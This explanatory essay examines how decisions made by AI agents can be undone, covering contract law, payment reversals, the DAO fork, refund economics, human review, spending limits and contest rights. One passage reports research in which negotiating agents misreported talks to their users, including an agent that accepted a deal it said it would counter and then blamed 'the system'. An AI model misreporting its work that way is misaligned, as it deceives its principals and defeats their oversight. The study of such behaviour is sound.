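Outside regulated markets, a party who wants to get out of a contract usually has to show a court that something was wrong with the agreement itself. The leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied most of the buy and sell offers on it. On 13 April 2017, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that generated these offers. The program stopped, and over six days the existing offers ran out. The exchange's software then wrongly treated two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

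By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a normal one. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

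Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. He hadn't foreseen the chain of failures that led to the trades, and he learned of the breakdown only afterwards, so he could not have left the program running to exploit it.

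The majority had a second reason, which matters more for ordinary bad deals. In their view, the customers were not mistaken about any term of the contracts, because both sides' programs had worked as written and had arrived at 10 bitcoin. The customers had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The majority reasoned that people who trade through such programs have chosen not to reserve a right to review the terms before being bound, and that a court should not add that right afterwards.

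The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. At 250 times the market price, this approach fits most people's sense of fairness better than the majority's does, but it is harder to apply at 1.3 times, and traders would have to guess where a court would draw the line, as they did on 6 May 2010.

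B2C2 won but did not get its bitcoin back. By the time of the trial, the price of bitcoin had risen so much that the first judge refused restoration as too expensive. Quoine did not have to return the coins, and the judge left the question of compensation through damages for a later stage.

The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. A language-model agent may accept an offer one day and reject the same offer the next, and nobody programmed either response in advance. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines how Singapore's rule might extend to such systems. The judgment helps somewhat, because it also refers to the knowledge of the person running the program. An owner who tells her agent to accept obviously mispriced offers before the seller notices would surely meet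 the test. The case is harder if she asked only for a good price, but the agent's saved notes show that it had identified the offer as a typing error. A court would have to decide whether those notes count as her knowledge.

### When an agent accepts a bad but clear offer

The packaging agent's original error was a more ordinary one: it accepted $1.14 a box from supplier A twenty minutes before supplier B quoted $1.02. On the reasoning in *Quoine*, the company would be unable to cancel the contract, because both sides understood the price and the company was wrong only about what else was available.

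American law has a rule for errors in automated dealings, but it wouldn't help here either. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, confirms that two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. It also lets an individual escape the effect of an error she makes when dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, if she types 100 boxes instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page, she can avoid the order as long as she tells the seller promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the boxes and hasn't benefited from them. This rule doesn't cover the packaging company, because it is not an individual and its agent made the choice. The official commentary leaves errors by the program itself to any checking procedure the parties have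 agreed on and to the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is binding only in countries that enact it, in whole or in part. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even when the result is unexpected. Under an optional exception, a supplier may not rely on an action by a company's automated agent if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

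That exception wouldn't cover a price of $1.14, because the manager had authorised anything up to $1.20. But if the agent misplaced a decimal point and offered $11.40, the company would probably not be bound under the optional provision. It could hardly have expected that offer, and a supplier that had been asking $1.18 should have realised this. Under the Singapore approach, the result might depend on whether anyone at the supplier saw the order before accepting it. In an earlier Singapore case, people ordered laser printers that a website had priced at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The courts voided the sales because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake. It is harder to show that a supplier knew of a mistake if its software accepts every order without anyone seeing it.

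A company that loses money on a trade made by an AI agent might recover the loss from the agent's provider. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy 10 chairs at $100 each, but the agent gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The law firm expects the customer to accuse the provider of gross negligence, which might allow a claim above the limit on damages in their contract. The seller of the chairs could then keep the sale, while the customer and the provider dispute who pays for it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on the law on human agents, since courts have long had to decide how much discretion a vague instruction gives.

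As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether a principal can cancel a contract that its language-model agent clearly accepted. The appeals court's decisions in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concern access to a website. In the closest ruling, from 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling makes it hard for a company to deny responsibility for what its software tells a customer, but the case did not involve a company trying to undo its own bad purchase.

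### Payments that exceed the instructions

A buyer who can't cancel a contract may still be able to recover the payment. In the United States, this depends less on what she told her agent than on how it paid. A legal alert published by Mondaq compares the rules:

| How the agent paid | Effect of exceeding its instructions | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the transfer if she gave the agent her login details | The consumer |
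| Consumer credit card | The payment is probably authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed | The merchant |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | The order binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

A consumer generally has 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error in a bank transfer or card charge. A business has up to a year to object to a wire, but the extra time helps little if the order was binding from the start. Once the supplier's bank has accepted a wire, the sender generally needs that bank's agreement to cancel it, and the grounds, which include duplicate payments and overpayments, are narrow. If the packaging agent loses its memory and wires the $3,000 deposit twice, the company has grounds to cancel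 the second payment, but it has none if the agent wires a single deposit for the wrong boxes.

These rules make sense for the bank, because it can check a password but not whether the manager wanted large or small boxes. They also mean she has to withdraw a faulty agent's access and tell the bank before the next payment, since complaining afterwards may achieve nothing.

The dispute between the customer and the agent's provider is much less settled. In the alert's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves an hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and board a connection. The passenger can argue that she never authorised an unusable ticket, while the provider can point to her settings. Visa now requires providers to register, verify the customer's instructions, enforce the limits she has set and keep records. These records would help establish what she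 asked for, but they can't show whether she would have accepted the connection if asked.

### The DAO and the 2016 Ethereum fork

A smart contract has no built-in role for a bank, exchange officer or judge. Ethereum is a blockchain, or shared ledger, and only the people who run its computers can reverse a completed transaction on it. They have to act together to do so, as they did in 2016.

The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract. In spring 2016, it raised ether worth about $150 million. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. Because of a flaw, the code sent an investor's withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June, an attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal each time a payment arrived. Such a program with a balance of 100 can collect 100 repeatedly, because the contract still shows the full balance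 at each request. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

The DAO's code happened to hold withdrawn money in a separate account for several weeks before anyone could spend it. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. An informal vote weighted by holdings was more than 85 per cent in favour, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July, most of the network switched to the new software. This change of rules, called a hard fork, restored the investors' funds without undoing five weeks of other people's transactions.

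The fork reversed the theft on only one ledger. A minority who believed that no one should rewrite a completed transaction kept running the old software. Their version became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the stolen coins.

The fork showed that "irreversible" on a blockchain means that no single party can reverse a transaction. A large enough majority still can, which slightly weakens a commitment that depends on nobody being able to release the money. In practice such a majority is very hard to assemble. In 2017 a fault froze about 500,000 ether in digital wallets written by the company Parity, and proposals for a similar rescue failed. The DAO's investors had several weeks to organise and the support of a large share of the community, but a packaging company that loses a deposit to a badly written smart contract would have neither.

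Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Anyone who sells such a contract, or deploys it for others as a business, must include a way to stop or interrupt it and make clear who can do so and when. The rule would not cover a smart contract that buys boxes. It also mainly affects future transfers, because stopping a contract leaves past ones in place.

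In November 2025, two months after the Act began to apply, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the article can be deleted. Companies that write such contracts should check whether it is still in force before designing them to comply with it.

### The price of being able to cancel

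Sellers can afford to offer refunds and free cancellation partly because most people rarely make the effort to use them. That effort would not deter an agent, which could book three refundable flights, check prices every hour and cancel the two that turned out more expensive. In an article published by Ifrim (2026), the payments consultant Shikko Nijland predicts that sellers will respond by charging more for flexibility, shortening refund periods and selling more on non-refundable terms.

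This is a prediction. Nijland's figures come from other organisations and mostly concern human shoppers. For example, American retailers took back goods worth $890 billion in 2024, and two thirds of them introduced return fees within a year. The figures suggest that sellers tighten their terms when returns become expensive, but they don't show that agents have caused this, or how often agents cancel.

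The effect could be large. Suppose each cancelled order costs a supplier $30. If customers cancel 5 per cent of orders, the supplier can cover this by adding $1.50 to the price of every order. If agents that cancel 40 per cent of the time come to place half the orders, and other customers still cancel 5 per cent, the supplier has to add $6.75. The other customers would then have reason to switch to a cheaper supplier that offers no refunds, because their own cancellations cost an average of only $1.50 per order. If only the agents' owners remained, the supplier would have to add $12.

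A cancellation fee of $30 would avoid most of this. An agent would then cancel only when doing so saved its owner more than $30, and careful customers would no longer pay for other people's cancellations. But sellers can't always charge a fee. European consumers, for instance, can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and sellers may not penalise them for it. Sellers there would have to include the cost of agents that cancel often in the price everybody pays.

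## Rules and designs that keep decisions open to change

A right to cancel lets a customer out of one order, but it is harder to stop using the technology that placed the order, and it gets harder the longer people use it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

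The packaging company faced the same dilemma. It needed two years to learn how its agent behaved, and in that time the cost of going back to manual buying rose from $1,000 to $66,000.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose faults show up early and are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasts. This is close to the economists' advice on option value. But knowing about a fault isn't always enough. Officials had legal warnings about Robodebt before it began, and nobody had to act on them. A safeguard therefore has to provide information and leave somebody able and willing to use it, with benefits that justify the burden.

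### Asking a person first

The most direct safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested how much control people want to keep and what they gain by it. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips whose values were private and differed between players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model acted as an adviser in one game, suggesting a move that the player could change. In another it was a coach and commented on a move the player had drafted. In the third it was a delegate and made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could also ignore the AI and play by hand.

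Afterwards, 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach. The rest wanted no help. But groups did best with delegates. Earlier groups without AI had captured 53.7 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Groups with access to delegates captured about 8 percentage points more, those with coaches 3 more and those with advisers less than 1 more.

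The delegate's lead is only suggestive, because it loses statistical significance once the researchers correct for having tested three kinds of help. The groups without AI also came from a previous study, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to receive help or not.

Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" for the adviser's poor results. Players changed 29 per cent of the offers they had asked the adviser for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But accepted AI-assisted offers were about as common in adviser games as in delegate games, and worth almost as much (3.20 against 3.29 points). The gap was bigger for offers that people made by hand, which were worth 2.68 points in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games, and the filter doesn't easily explain that difference. Time pressure may also have worsened the adviser's results, since players had 60 seconds a turn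 and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI.

A bad trade in this game lost a player only a few chips, so the experiment couldn't measure the benefit of having a chance to stop a disastrous contract. A manager might sensibly accept slightly worse deals on average for that chance.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found that much of the benefit of involving a user comes before the bargaining starts. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others, it could consult a user, played by another model, who also had to consent to the final deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more for their side on average. The gain was 7 per cent when the user gave guidance only in an opening conversation and then left everything to the agent, and it disappeared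 when the user gave no guidance.

This doesn't contradict the chip game, because Zhu and colleagues measured the whole group's gains, while Pan and colleagues measured one side's. The increase was largest in haggling over a single price or sum of money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There was no clear increase in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from a swap.

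Having to answer to a user also made the agents less honest. In 13 per cent of runs with a user, the agent misreported the talks to the user, whose consent it needed, for example by giving the wrong figure for the other side's offer. One agent told its user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the standing proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". The overall rate of misconduct towards users ranged from 1.6 per cent of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 per cent with the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The users were simulated and could not see the messages between the agents. A manager who approves contracts should be able to read the supplier's own messages so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

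### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

People often follow the software even when they have the right documents. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers gave the correct grade 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into categories until 2019, the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in a hundred. A rate that low could mean that the software was usually right or that clerks routinely approved whatever it produced.

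More encouraging evidence comes from a child-protection office in Pennsylvania, where a software fault meant that staff who screened calls were, for a time, shown some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form an opinion without the score.

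Review seems to work when the reviewer has another source of information and time to use it. A company can test whether its review works by planting errors among the orders awaiting a manager's approval, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If the manager misses eight out of ten planted errors, she is probably catching only about a fifth of the real ones.

### Spending limits, delays and trading halts

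A spending limit needs nobody's attention until the agent reaches it. A limit of $5,000 per order would still allow fifty orders of $4,900, or $245,000 in all, so the company also needs a limit on the day's total. Totals can grow quickly, as when Knight Capital's faulty program lost about $10 million a minute. The limit should also sit in separate software, such as the bank's, where the agent can't change it. Even then, it restricts only the size of a mistake and wouldn't stop an order for ten thousand boxes in the wrong size if they cost the same as the right ones.

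A delay holds a decision for a fixed time and then lets it take effect unless somebody objects. Zhu and colleagues suggest this "veto window" to keep the benefits of delegation while giving users back some control. If the company holds an order before sending it, a veto requires no rollback because the supplier hasn't received the order.

If the manager is ill for a day, an approval rule stops every purchase, while a veto window lets them all through. Approval therefore suits actions where a mistake would do more harm than a missed opportunity, such as signing a long contract, and a veto window suits routine orders that the company must not miss.

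Stock exchanges have the most experience with automatic pauses. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in a widely used share-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. A pause this short can interrupt programs that are reacting to each other, though it gives a committee no time to deliberate.

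Longer pauses have a mixed record. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. They did this four times in March 2020. Trading resumed each time without a breakdown, but on three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. A pause could not resolve investors' worries about the pandemic.

A badly designed trading halt can cause the rush to sell that it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after they fell 7 per cent. Once prices had fallen 5 per cent, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry before the market closed. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days.

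Nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without a halt, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. It suggests that pauses help most when the trading itself is the problem. That is probably the case when a purchasing agent that normally orders once a month places five orders in an hour. The company can stop the agent automatically, as long as someone reviews the orders before it restarts.

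### Rights to contest a decision

A person who is refused a flat or a loan can't set the landlord's or lender's limits. The law may instead let her find out why, correct her data and ask a human being to look again. As of early December 2026, only some of these rights apply:

| Law | What the person can ask for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), European Union | Correction of personal data, and an explanation and human review of fully automated decisions with serious effects | In force since 2018 |
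| AI Act, European Union | An explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision | Main duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, Colorado | An explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | Starts on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

The GDPR's right to human review has a gap, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to escape it by having an employee click "approve". The European Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled for an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract of €10 a month. Companies must explain the procedure they actually applied to someone's data in a form that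 person can understand, so handing over a formula isn't enough. (The European Commission has proposed loosening the article on automated decisions, in the same package that would delete the rule on smart contracts.)

The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

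The right to an explanation in Article 86 may formally apply already, because it is outside the chapter whose dates moved. In practice it would be hard to use. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the company making a decision needs information from the system's maker to explain that decision, and the maker's duty to supply it is among those postponed.

Colorado's law covers education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. After a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Having a person make the final choice doesn't exempt a company. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives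 the example of a manager who mainly interviews the applicants an AI has ranked highest. The ranking may still count as a material influence on the hiring decision.

Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but the attorney general cannot yet enforce the law. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block it. Under a court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file its request, and enforcement must wait until 14 days after the court rules on it. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), but they apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers.

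The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord charges her two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord must tell her the score and what data produced it. If her rental history contains an eviction that never happened, she can have that corrected, but not the score itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision and must not simply defer to the score.

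The landlord can refuse the review if it isn't commercially reasonable. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the company must support such a refusal with specific evidence, and that harm to the consumer is one of the factors. The August draft went further by including a presumption in favour of review for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. That would make the safeguard stronger for decisions that are harder to undo.

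An appeal may succeed too late to reverse the decision. The October draft allowed 45 days to complete a review. If an applicant waits 30 days to learn why a landlord refused her a flat and then appeals at once, the whole process could take 75 days, and somebody else will probably be living there by then. The landlord can compensate her by offering her the next flat, but can't restore her chance at the first one.

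### An appeal doesn't repair the system

An appeal can correct a decision without correcting the software that made it. Suppose a landlord's software treats a blank field as an eviction and wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 5 per cent of them appeal and win, 50 get a new decision, the other 950 do not, and the software still refuses the next applicant with a blank field. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt likewise corrected individual decisions but left the system in place.

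Colorado's lawmakers kept the individual remedy but dropped most of the duties that could have exposed faults affecting many people. Jones Walker lists the requirements removed from the earlier version of the law: a duty of care to prevent discrimination, a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment and a duty to report problems to the attorney general. Companies no longer have to look for such faults, but these may still come to light because companies must keep records for three years and people can sue under anti-discrimination law. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority can order a company to change or stop its processing for everybody.

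Colorado's law covers public benefits, but the attorney general's office takes the view that it doesn't bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If that view is right, a state agency that ran a scheme like Robodebt would have no duty to offer these reviews. A simple fix would be to require any organisation that loses an appeal to search its records for other people affected by the same fault.

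### Keeping a way out for years

A company that wants to be able to leave a system in three years has to start preparing now. Since January 2025, European banks have needed written exit plans for the suppliers of their most important software. The European Union's Data Act also gives cloud customers a right to switch provider, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027.

The GDPR's right to data portability lets a person take the data she supplied to a service, but not what the service inferred about her. The right also belongs only to individuals, so the packaging company would have to negotiate for its agent's notes on which suppliers deliver late. Portability can still lower prices for customers who never switch. The economist Brian Viard found in a 2007 study that phone companies cut their prices after American businesses were allowed, in 1993, to keep their toll-free numbers when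 they switched carriers.

Using two suppliers keeps an alternative ready to use. If the company sends a tenth of its orders, or 12,000 boxes a year, through a second agent that pays 3 cents more per box, it spends an extra $360 a year. In return, it gets a running price comparison and a second agent that is already doing the job. Shared standards reduce the cost of connecting the second agent. The arrangement offers less protection if both agents run on the same model, because they may then make the same mistake at the same time.

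A manual fallback needs practice as well as a handbook. When ransomware struck the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, the company kept many of its plants going by hand, partly because some workers remembered how. The packaging company can't count on its workers remembering. If one employee handles the orders by hand for a day each month, at $50 an hour, the practice costs $4,800 a year. It might save $25,000 in training and lost knowledge if the company has to give up the agent, so it pays for itself only if the chance of that is above 19 per cent a year. A hospital or benefits agency, where a day without a working system hurts people, should practise even if the chance is much lower.

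### Expiry dates and routine renewal

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a system by default, so its supporters have to organise to keep it, rather than its opponents having to organise to end it.

Supporters of a law with an expiry date often get it renewed easily. In November 1974 the British Parliament passed anti-terrorism powers that would expire after six months, then renewed or re-enacted them until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005 and made 14 of them permanent the following year. But sometimes laws do lapse. The American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and three surveillance powers expired in 2020.

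Legislators should renew good laws, so renewal isn't in itself evidence of failure. It is a problem when they renew laws regardless of merit. If a law faces a renewal vote every five years and each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the law has about an even chance of lasting 35 years. In Texas, staff examine each state agency before its expiry date and recommend changes. Most agencies survive, many of them with changes, so the review probably achieves more than the threat of abolition.

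An expiry date can also make a rule stricter. Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. That grace period then ends unless legislators extend it, so the companies that benefit from it have to lobby to keep it.

An expiry date might not stop a treaty enforced by AI from binding people for centuries, and it could also end a treaty that has no replacement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026 with no successor.

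When an ordinary treaty lapses, officials stop carrying it out. An AI enforcer would also need to lose its power when the treaty lapses. For instance, its orders could depend on a digital key that both governments must renew every ten years. But then either government could end the treaty by refusing to renew the key. If one country expects to be far stronger by the tenth year, the other will see the danger from the start and may begin to rearm in the seventh. The treaty would then fail because of an expected shift in power, which is the problem AI enforcement was supposed to help with.

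A long notice period would reduce this risk. If either country declined to renew, the limits would hold for another five years, giving the other time to prepare. Parts of the treaty could also expire separately. The ban on sending armed drones across the border could last until both sides agreed to end it, while the AI's rulings on new weapons lapsed after five years unless a joint panel of people confirmed them. The panel would then review the rulings, where the AI is most likely to be wrong, without renegotiating the ban. The panel might deadlock, so the treaty would have to specify which rule applies in the meantime.

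### What flexibility costs

Rules that are open to revision can also be weakened, and well-funded groups can afford to take part in every revision. Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, to take effect in February 2026. Legislators postponed the start to June, then replaced the law in May, before it took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that the original law had drawn a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year before anyone has to comply with the new rules, or else a grace period or staged start. He also objected that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs.

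That objection is reasonable, and the first law may well have been clumsy, but legislators rewrote it before they had any experience of how it worked. Collingridge's case for flexibility assumes that people revise a decision because they have learned something about its effects, whereas people who change a rule before it takes effect have mostly learned who dislikes it.

Delay can also discourage improvement. In Europe, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates falls under the AI Act only if its maker significantly changes the design afterwards. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a final deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use, but private companies have no such deadline. A firm with an old hiring tool therefore has a reason to leave the design alone, even if it has faults.

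For a business, the most obvious drawback of flexibility is delay. If a supplier offers 3 per cent off an $11,400 order for six hours, a company that waits out a 24-hour veto window loses the $342 discount. Flexibility also weakens promises, since a supplier won't rely on an order or a price limit if it knows the manager changes them at will.

Timing can ease the conflict. If the company uses its veto before it sends an acceptance, the supplier only notices that the buyer replies slightly more slowly, and it can treat every acceptance as final. Similarly, the manager can review the price limit every quarter but keep it fixed during a negotiation. The commitment then holds for as long as the other side needs to rely on it, and she can still correct a bad limit within three months.

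### Choosing safeguards for a purchasing agent

The packaging company can now decide which of its agent's actions a person should approve. Suppose a proper check takes the manager half an hour, which costs $25. The agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of cases, and she catches 60 per cent of those. A check then prevents a mistake 1.2 per cent of the time, so it is worthwhile when a mistake would cost the company more than about $2,100 after any refund or cancellation.

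| Action | Loss that remains if it is wrong | Average saving from a check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly order that the supplier will cancel for $300 | $300 | $3.60 | Limit on the day's total, and an automatic stop after repeated orders |
| $3,000 deposit that the supplier may keep | $3,000 | $36 | Approval before payment |
| Year's contract at 12 cents a box too much | $14,400 | $173 | Three quotes, then approval with the suppliers' own messages attached |
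| Revealing the $1.20 price limit | $9,600 | $115, if she reads every message | Keep the limit in separate software that blocks higher offers |

The monthly order costs $11,400, nearly four times as much as the deposit, but it needs less protection because the company can get out of it cheaply. The disclosure in the last row should be prevented, since it can't be undone and reading every message would take far longer than half an hour. The agent can bargain towards its $1.00 target without knowing the maximum.

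These results depend heavily on the manager's attention. If she received so many routine requests that she approved almost everything and caught only 10 per cent of mistakes, a check would be worth $25 only for losses above $12,500. Checking the deposit would no longer be worthwhile, and checking the contract barely would be. Sending her the monthly orders as well could therefore make the company less safe. The 2 per cent error rate is also a guess, and first-proposal bias suggests it is too low for contracts, so the company should measure it with planted errors and comparison quotes.

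The company should also be able to reverse its decision to use an agent at all. The agent's authority should expire at six months unless the manager renews it, because the company can still afford to go back to manual buying at that point. Before renewing, the manager should compare the agent's prices with the second agent's, check how many planted errors she caught, and have someone place a day's orders by hand.
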